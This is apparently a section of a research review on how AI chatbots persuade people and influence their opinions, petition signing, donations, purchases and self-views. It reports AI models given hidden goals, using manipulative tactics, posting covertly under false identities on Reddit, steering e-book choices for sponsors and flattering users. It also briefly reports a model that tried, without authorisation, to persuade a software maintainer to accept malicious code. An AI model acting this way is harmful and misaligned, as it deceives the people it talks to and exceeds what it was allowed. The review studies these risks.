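The experiments above do not show whether AI persuades better than people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found too little evidence to say that AI and people differ overall in persuasiveness. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds had practically identical effects.

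*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people chosen for their skill and paid to win. In the first three of its four studies, British participants rated a policy statement, exchanged messages with a persuader and rated the statement again. They did not know whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group had a neutral chat. The models had instructions to supply information, the approach that had worked best in 2025.

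The first study used three groups of human persuaders: a random set of online workers, the best tenth of 1,154 workers who had competed in a four-round persuasion tournament, and elite debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the policy issues that everyone argued about. The third study recruited professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The best performers in every group except the random workers could win up to £1,000.

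| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues sent a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Skill and preparation helped the human persuaders, but no group was as persuasive as the AI. Of the participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a person. The AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

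The second study tested whether coaching could close the gap. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Their persuasive effect rose by 1 point, which could be due to chance. In study-by-study estimates, the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

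The AI had normally answered almost at once, with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted the AI to roughly human length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters, who were some of the best in the world. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an uncertainty range from −1.7 to 1.6. The restricted AI still seems to have been much more persuasive than an ordinary person.

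The limits changed length and speed together, so the test does not show which mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues again point to the number of claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups in the first two studies, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. But coaching raised the debaters' number of claims by 1.6, or 54%, which implies a total of fewer than five. The coached debaters were as persuasive as the slowed AI with less than half as many claims, so something else must have helped them.

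Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense of whether their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

Some features of the set-up favoured the AI. Nobody could paste in prepared text, and the human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. Canvassers normally work face to face, and friends or doctors can draw on a relationship that these strangers lacked. The study shows that AI is the better persuader in typed conversation between strangers, which is how some campaigns now reach voters.

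### Raising real money

The fourth study measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers or, in the control group, to an AI about a neutral topic. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, which had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude had instructions to explain what a donation achieves in practice.

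Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (uncertainty range 11.3 to 18.1). The AI increased both the share of people who gave and the average gift among those who gave.

The money was real, but it was a small bonus for taking part. Asking people for £10 a month from their own accounts would be a harder test. Four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants donated. The section "Experiments on changing actions" covers petition signing and the weak link between changed opinions and changed behaviour.

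### Does personal information help?

Many warnings about AI persuasion concern personalisation. The best-known evidence that it works comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated a topic online against either another person or GPT-4. In some debates the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than those who debated a person without it. When these two kinds of opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time.

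That comparison changes two things at once, since it sets an AI with personal data against a human without it. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the data's effect. The article originally reported this difference as statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 49% higher odds with the data, with an uncertainty range from 3% lower to 128% higher, so the data may have helped a great deal or not at all.

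Results from other trials conflict. Participants in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* rated messages that matched their political ideology as more persuasive, and were willing to donate slightly more to politicians who used them. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested political advertisements that ChatGPT had fitted to people's personalities. These were slightly more persuasive than generic ones, according to the review of earlier work in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024). The same review describes an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts that found no significant benefit from giving GPT-4 demographic and political data. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* also found that tailored messages were not clearly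 more persuasive than a generic one.

The size of the studies explains part of the disagreement. A few hundred people are too few to distinguish a small benefit of personalisation from no benefit. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues was large enough, and it estimated the benefit at 0.43 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.22 to 0.64. The researchers tried several ways of using personal data, and none added more than 1 point. Personalisation therefore seems to increase persuasion slightly.

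Personalisation can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested donation appeals and found that personalised ones raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies, so a campaign with unreliable data about its audience could do better with generic appeals.

These trials mostly measure how much more persuasive a system becomes when it is given facts about someone. In a conversation, the person also states their own reasons and objections, and any competent chatbot will respond to them, as the chatbots in the 2024 conspiracy experiments did with each believer's own evidence. The "generic" chatbot in a personalisation trial therefore already fits its arguments to the listener, so demographic data can add less. The trials do not test a chatbot that remembers months of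 private conversations, which would know far more about the person than age and party.

### How long the effects last

Several teams have gone back to their participants:

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---:|
| Conspiracy theories (2024) | 2 months | Nearly all |
| US election (2024) | 1 month | About a third |
| UK policy issues (2025 study) | 1 month | 36–42% |
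| UK policy issues (2026 study) | 5–10 months | 14% |

The last row comes from a September 2026 survey in which 2,782 people from the first three studies by Hackenburg and colleagues rated their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

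Most of the fading probably happens early. If an effect lost 60% of its size every month, only about 1% would remain after five months (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01), much less than 14%. This comparison is rough because the one-month and later figures come from different studies. The remaining 1.9 points are also evidence that participants were not merely being polite.

It is unclear why the effects on conspiracy beliefs lasted so much better. This may be because people who give up a fringe belief hear little afterwards to revive it, whereas people who change their view on immigration or taxes keep hearing arguments for their old position. These follow-ups all measured the effects of one or a few conversations. It remains untested whether regular conversations would sustain or strengthen an effect.

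### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure persuasion among people who had not signed up for a study. They chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A user who changes their mind can award a "delta" to the person who persuaded them. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, the researchers posted AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users.

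The researchers did not ask the forum's users or moderators for consent, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. Some comments were written under a false identity, such as that of a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some of the replies, another model first inferred traits such as age, gender and political views from the user's posting history.

A draft paper reported that the AI comments earned deltas several times as often as human users' comments. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers apologised and decided not to publish.

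The experiment avoided some weaknesses of the paid studies. The users had picked their own topics, could ignore any comment, and had no experimenter to please. But people on this forum have asked to be persuaded, which makes them unusual. The comparison with human users was also not randomised. Many human comments on such a forum are brief or careless, so beating their average doesn't require much persuasive skill. Since the paper was never published, its result is weak evidence about how persuasive AI is. It is better evidence that AI accounts can take part in a debate for months without most people noticing.

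### From paid participants to voters

The laboratory effects depend on attention that campaigns rarely get. In the 2026 study, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants in the 2025 study could leave after two exchanges without losing pay, but they stayed for seven on average, so many must have found the conversation interesting enough to continue. But they had signed up to take part in research. People who would never do that may be harder to engage, and the experiments did not include them.

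Nobody in these experiments argues back on the participant's behalf, either. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments give some idea of the effect a reply can have, since they more than reversed the effect of the first conversation. But they were stronger than a normal reply, because participants also learned that the first chatbot had misled them.

Voters may discount a chatbot that they think is working for the other side. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. Knowing that a message comes from an AI seems to matter less. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. A campaign's own chatbot might therefore persuade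 fewer people than a general assistant that voters regard as neutral.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from 2026, including a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. The reports do not show whether these conversations changed any votes. A campaign could test this by choosing at random which voters receive the AI's messages. Public records in the United States show who voted, so researchers could measure the effect on turnout directly. The records do not show whom people voted for, so researchers would still have to rely on what voters tell them to measure the effect on vote choice.

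## Experiments on changing actions

Someone can support a cause for years without doing anything for it. Signing a petition requires giving a name and an email address, and donating requires giving up money, but an opinion score doesn't measure whether a person is willing to do either. The score can also rise without changing what anyone does. A person whose support for a policy goes from 20 to 35 out of 100 still opposes it and probably won't sign a petition for it, while a person who starts at 90 may sign as soon as someone asks.

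*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) cites research from other fields in which effects on attitudes did not always match effects on behaviour. The experiments on conspiracy theories by Costello and colleagues show a similar mismatch. Chatbots changed beliefs by similar amounts whether they argued for a theory or against it, but arguing against a theory greatly improved the mock social media posts participants wrote, while arguing for one had little effect on the posts.

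### Signing real petitions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom, one in September 2025 and one in March 2026. Each used eight real petitions, on subjects such as voting reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs, and participants discussed one chosen at random. The AI was instructed to get the person to sign without revealing this aim. Conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling.

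Participants could then sign the petition on a separate website. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

| Action | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directed charity money to the petition's organisation rather than elsewhere | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
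| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 points | not measured |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money (maximum 100) | +2.3 clicks | not measured |

*AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the share of people who signed petitions rose from about 21% to about 40% in the second experiment. The experiments used different AI models, different instructions and some different petitions, so the larger effect in the second does not show that newer models are better at getting people to sign.

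The effects were smaller when the action required money or effort from participants. People gave an average of 8 pence more from bonuses of 50 pence to £4. The effect on clicking came partly from one petition, about child poverty, and could have been due to chance when that petition was excluded. The experiments therefore give strong evidence that a short chat can get people to take actions that require little money or effort, but much weaker evidence about actions that require more.

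### Whether changed opinions predict action

The conversations also made opinions more favourable on average. Hackenburg and colleagues compared conditions to find out whether the methods that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 conditions, combining each of five AI models with three types of persuasive instruction. The second had eight, one for each persuasion strategy.

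The correlation (r) between effects on support for the petition and effects on signing it was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither differs detectably from zero. An r of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise together in a perfect straight line, and an r of 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

These figures are imprecise because there were so few conditions. The standard calculation gives a 95% uncertainty range of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. The first range makes it unlikely that effects on opinion closely predict effects on signing, though a moderate relationship is still possible. The second range is too wide to rule out much.

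Random error also pulls such correlations towards zero. Each condition in the first experiment had only about 430 people, so chance could shift its signing rate by around four points in either direction. The second experiment had larger groups, but its strategies all raised signing by similar amounts, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, so there was little difference for opinions to predict.

The lack of a relationship is harder to blame on noise alone because fifteen conditions, and even eight, were enough to reveal a strong pattern for opinions. Conditions in which people said they had learned more also changed opinions more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The equivalent correlations with signing were −0.15 and −0.16.

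In the first experiment, telling the AI to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but it was no better at getting signatures. In the second experiment, it was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for signing. Helping people form a specific plan to act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6. An AI that could choose among all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

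Even if the correlation across conditions were exactly zero, the people who signed could be the same people whose opinions had changed. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also compared people who already supported a petition with everyone else. Opinions changed mainly among non-supporters, while the increase in signing came mainly from supporters. The researchers checked whether this was because supporters had little room to move up the opinion scale, and concluded that it was not.

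This comparison was exploratory and needs to be replicated, but it gives a plausible reason for the weak correlation. Campaigns may need facts to convert opponents, but getting supporters to act may mostly require asking them. An experiment that measured only opinions would miss the effect on supporters, because those who sign have not changed their minds.

### Manipulative tactics and their results

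The AI in the petition experiments hid its aim, but the researchers did not measure how often it used unfair tactics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study of the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, measured both how often the model used manipulative tactics ("propensity") and how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour ("efficacy").

The study had 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Depending on their group, they considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two food supplements. A third of them read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to the AI, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. The researchers told the AI to use manipulative tactics with half of these participants, and told it not to deceive the other half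 or make things up.

Participants then faced choices that seemed to have real consequences. They could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, and they could give up part of a bonus to donate, invest or get a trial supply of a supplement. The researchers explained afterwards that the charities, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

| Outcome | Read cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
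|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
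| Health: paid for a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The rows on changed views cover only people who started on the other side. In most rows, the AI changed views far more than actions. Among the six actions, only signing a petition and investing a bonus increased by more than chance would readily explain. The investing result is ambiguous because people put the money into whatever plan they had settled on, so a higher figure may mean that the AI made them more confident in their plan rather than more obedient.

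The effect on petitions is smaller than in the British experiments, but the results are not directly comparable. DeepMind's control group read one-sided arguments instead of having a neutral chat, so the study measures the AI's effect beyond that of reading arguments. Participants also saw only a petition that matched their final opinion, so nobody could sign for the AI's side while still disagreeing with it. The AI could still persuade people who already agreed with its side to sign.

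To measure the AI's propensity to manipulate, another language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. The AI used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when not. But the version instructed to manipulate was no more effective than the other on any of the four policy outcomes. Across all three subjects, the two versions differed detectably on three of twelve outcomes, all of them beliefs rather than actions.

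People were less likely to move towards the AI's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely in conversations where it disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news. The researchers did not assign individual tactics at random, so these results do not show that appealing to fear made the AI less persuasive. The AI may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

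Studies therefore need to measure both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people change, because a model that often uses them without success still treats people badly, and one that rarely uses them may still be very persuasive. This matters for company thresholds on manipulation, which the section "Tests without human participants and the rules that ask for evidence" covers. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows how much more often the manipulative version used them in health, where it changed more minds.

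The health results were also weaker partly because the comparison group's health cards, which were written as reviews from other users, changed more minds than the cards on policy or finance did. This left the AI less room to do better. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health.

Responses differed most between India and the other two countries. Indian participants were more likely to sign, pay or ask for advice on policy and health, even though fewer of them became more certain of their existing view. But these comparisons combine people who talked to the AI with those who read cards, so they don't show that the AI had a stronger effect in any one country.

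### Sponsored products in a chat

Companies have a financial reason to influence what people buy. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes how Google put advertisements in its AI search summaries in 2025 and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how well a chatbot can steer a purchase. The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. For each person, they secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Someone unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

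| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed and identified the promotion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Placed high in ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Shown first by a chatbot, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

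The last column shows how accurately people named the promoted books, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias. The differences came mainly from the instruction to persuade, which had a similar effect with all five AI models in the experiment. The chat format made little difference by itself.

The chatbots rarely invented facts. They praised the sponsored books, described them at greater length and linked them to what the reader had said they liked. They added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Portraying the alternatives unfavourably was more closely associated with success than praising the sponsored books was. But the chatbots chose their own tactics, so this may partly reflect which readers were easier to persuade. Hiding the promotion made a chatbot less persuasive, apparently because it treated the books more evenly.

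The 5.7-point reduction with labels could be due to chance, but the true effect may also have been larger, since the uncertainty range runs from an increase of about 1 point to a reduction of 12 points. Even with a 12-point reduction, a persuasive chatbot would still have far more influence than search results. The labelled and unlabelled versions also ran about two weeks apart with separately recruited people, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment. People may also overlook labels. In an earlier experiment, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), 29 of 60 people whose chatbot disclosed its advertising neither noticed nor clicked on the disclosure.

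Salvi and colleagues then offered participants a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no detectable difference between groups. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbots had created real conviction, but the test supports only the narrower conclusion that people valued the books they had been steered to no less than other people valued theirs. Most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

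Nobody in this experiment spent their own money, and a bad choice of novel does little harm. Customers would be more careful with a chatbot promoting a loan or a medicine, but it could also harm them more. On the other hand, the sponsored books were selected at random. An advertiser would try to match products to people, which could make their choices easier to steer.

There is little evidence from real shopping. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) linked people's chatbot conversations to their web browsing. People often visited a brand's website after a chatbot named it, but many were already customers. After adjusting for this, they still found more movement towards named brands than towards similar brands the chatbot had not named. They could not observe purchases and did not randomise which brands the chatbots named. Both authors work for Scrunch AI, which has a commercial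 interest in the question.

A chatbot could also steer customers by choosing which questions to ask. If a sponsored laptop is light but has a short battery life, the chatbot can ask how important weight is and never mention the battery. The customer answers truthfully, and the chatbot bases its recommendation on those answers. Checking the chatbot's statements for false claims would not reveal this steering. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies it with simulated shoppers, so its effect on real shoppers is unknown.

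### A chatbot's personality and donations

Changing a chatbot's manner seems to affect people's actions much less than giving it a goal. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people talked for three minutes to a chatbot raising money for a fictitious wildlife charity. Each person talked to one of eight versions, which were either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

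Donations did not differ detectably between the eight versions. People gave slightly more when the chatbot was pessimistic, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted, but the result had only borderline statistical significance. The difference in tone accounted for only about 1% of the variation in donations. With around 45 people per version, the experiment could have missed other small effects. People also did not perceive some of the personalities as intended. In a separate check, only about a quarter recognised the optimistic, submissive chatbots as submissive.

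People trusted the pessimistic chatbots less and thought them less competent, but gave them no less money. Across all participants, those who trusted their chatbot more gave more. Generous people may simply be more trusting, so this correlation does not show that making a chatbot more trustworthy would raise donations. The experiment also cannot show whether talking to a chatbot raised donations at all, because every participant talked to a chatbot that asked for money.

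### Costly actions, unwilling targets and automated purchases

All of these experiments measured small actions, usually within minutes of a conversation. None tested whether an AI could get someone to change their diet, move their savings or give money every month. The effect of one chat may also be brief, as the effect on donations was in the comparison with professional canvassers. It is unknown whether a chatbot that kept asking would build a habit of giving or put people off.

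Everyone also agreed to take part, and most were paid to hold the conversation that was meant to influence them. An experiment on opinions suggests how much this matters. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a general-purpose chatbot. Over eight weeks, the chatbot slipped in arguments against some participants' views of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Others used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

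The hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which could be due to chance, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. Four in ten people in the hidden group never encountered the topic, even though the researchers had added features to encourage conversations about the economy. The rest usually saw a brief mention. The hidden arguments also made people slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot.

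These results suggest that a chatbot would have less effect in everyday use than in the petition experiments, because few people would discuss a petition for seven minutes. But Velez and colleagues did not measure actions. If supporters mainly need to be asked to sign, a brief mention with a link might change actions more than a brief argument changes opinions. An experiment could test this by counting signatures during ordinary chatbot use.

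Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence that the persuasive effects found in studies occur in the real world. This is a fair challenge to predictions of dramatic effects, but it is less informative about modest ones, which would be hard to see in an election result or a company's sales without a control group.

Experiments with consenting participants also don't cover an AI that tries to influence someone on its own initiative in order to finish a task. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a model in one of the institute's cybersecurity tests tried, without authorisation, to persuade the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer had not agreed to take part in a persuasion experiment, and the request concerned their ordinary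 work.

Assistants that buy things and send messages for their users can change what happens without persuading anyone. In the e-book experiment, a reader saw several books and made the final choice. An assistant with permission to spend could pick the sponsored book itself, and the user might see only a receipt. Asking whether the user changed their mind would then miss the effect. Researchers would have to randomly assign whether an assistant has a sponsor, compare what it buys with what its user would have chosen, and record how often the user checks the order or sends it back. For messages, they would also need to follow the recipients, who may not know that an AI wrote what they received.

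## Experiments on influence that nobody intended

A chatbot can influence people even when nobody is using it to promote a candidate or sell a product. It may agree with whatever a user has just said, suggest sentences that favour one opinion, or give a kind reply that leaves a mistake uncorrected. Researchers usually study these behaviours by exaggerating them through instructions or training, then comparing the result with an alternative. A flattering chatbot may look harmful compared with one that criticises its users, but nearly harmless compared with a neutral one. Neither comparison shows what people would have done without a chatbot.

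### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed what a user had done or was thinking of doing 49% more often, on average, than people did. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts where the forum had blamed the writer, so the human rate of siding with the writer was zero by design. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

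The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined being the person at fault in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. In the third, people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the difference between the sycophantic and disapproving versions, in points on a seven-point scale.

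| Experiment | People | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People also wrote to the other person in the quarrel, and half of them apologised or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with three-quarters after a disapproving one. In both the first and third experiments, people's wish to consult the same adviser again was 13% higher after a sycophantic reply. Telling people the reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not detectably reduce its effect on their judgement.

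The effects were smaller in real quarrels, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. Nobody established who was at fault in those quarrels, so some people who became more confident that they were right may have been correct.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments had no neutral group, because people often read neutral replies as approval, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built a neutral chatbot by using a second pass through the model to remove affirming language from its replies. Among 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. This suggests that criticism accounts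 for a good part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found, although the two teams measured different outcomes.

### Political views and self-regard

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o in the first experiment. Some used the ordinary model, while others used a version told either to affirm or to question their view. A control group chatted about cats and dogs. The later experiments added newer models and the topics of abortion, immigration and healthcare.

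Short conversations with the sycophantic version made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeing version did the opposite. The sycophantic version also raised people's opinion of themselves, compared with the average person, on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People considered the sycophantic version unbiased and the disagreeing version highly biased.

The third experiment separated two parts of sycophancy by having some chatbots offer facts and others only validation or disagreement. One-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme and certain, while validation accounted for their enjoyment. This fits the persuasion experiments, in which much of the effect came from facts.

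*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that the ordinary models had no effect on attitudes in these experiments. The findings therefore show what strong sycophancy can do, but not that everyday chatbots are making people more extreme.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), a smaller study, also found little difference. In it, 200 Americans discussed three policy questions, including a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the default, one that put accuracy above agreement, one that was mildly sycophantic and one that was strongly sycophantic. People changed their ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no detectable difference between versions. Each version had only about 50 people, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

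### Comparing a chatbot with no chatbot

In Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment, about 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and how much tax someone owed. They first said which way they were leaning. The control group then decided alone, while the others decided after chatting with a chatbot for up to four minutes. The chatbot was either similar to ordinary consumer products or had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning.

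The ordinary version of the chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. Making it more sycophantic weakened this effect, but the two sides did not end up detectably further apart than in the control group. Of the 249 researchers whom the team asked to predict the result, 82% thought AI advice would push the two sides apart.

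Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn something from a biased adviser and allow for the bias, much as the warned users did in the simulations described earlier. Someone who hears five arguments for their plan and three against it may not have considered those three before. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. People who used AI less than once a week converged less, perhaps because they were less used to discounting its flattery.

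Where there is no correct answer, however, it is not necessarily an improvement for people's answers to become more similar. A chatbot that leads a generous person and a thrifty one to give more similar amounts may have drawn both away from their own values. These results are also more reassuring than those on personal conflicts, perhaps partly because people have less pride at stake in a tax calculation than in a quarrel with a partner. Conlon and Schwardmann also cite a less reassuring finding. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), by Batista and Griffiths, reports that AI use may heighten confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) in a classic reasoning puzzle.

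### Why people rate the flattering version higher

In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people described a personal problem and discussed it briefly with three unlabelled chatbots: one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it often said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other chatbots to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

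People seeking personal advice can rarely check it on the spot. Someone who believes they were right in a quarrel has reason to think a reply that agrees with them is accurate, and participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called sycophantic replies "objective" or "fair". People also enjoy feeling understood, and a rating at the end of a chat captures that feeling before they have acted on the advice and seen how it turned out.

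People rated Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version lower than the default on five-point scales, by about 0.8 points for respect, 0.6 for satisfaction and 0.5 for trust. In a separate test without human participants, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default. A company choosing between them by user ratings would probably pick the less reliable one, as the theory of approval training predicts.

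More flattery does not always earn higher ratings. Naveed and Fain found no detectable difference in ratings between the default version and the two sycophantic ones. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time. Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces are unlikely to solve the problem. Both the finding and the argument could be right if ratings keep sycophancy at a level users find comfortable without pushing it higher.

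### Writing with slanted suggestions

A writing assistant can influence people who want help only with the wording. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some received suggestions from an assistant the researchers had set up to favour one side. These people were twice as likely as those who wrote without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, according to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*. They were also more likely to express the same opinion in a survey afterwards, and mostly did not notice the influence.

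The researchers slanted these suggestions deliberately, but training data can also slant an assistant. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes an experiment in which AI suggestions drew writing towards Western norms. Indian participants wrote about Indian festivals and foods in more generic or exoticised terms.

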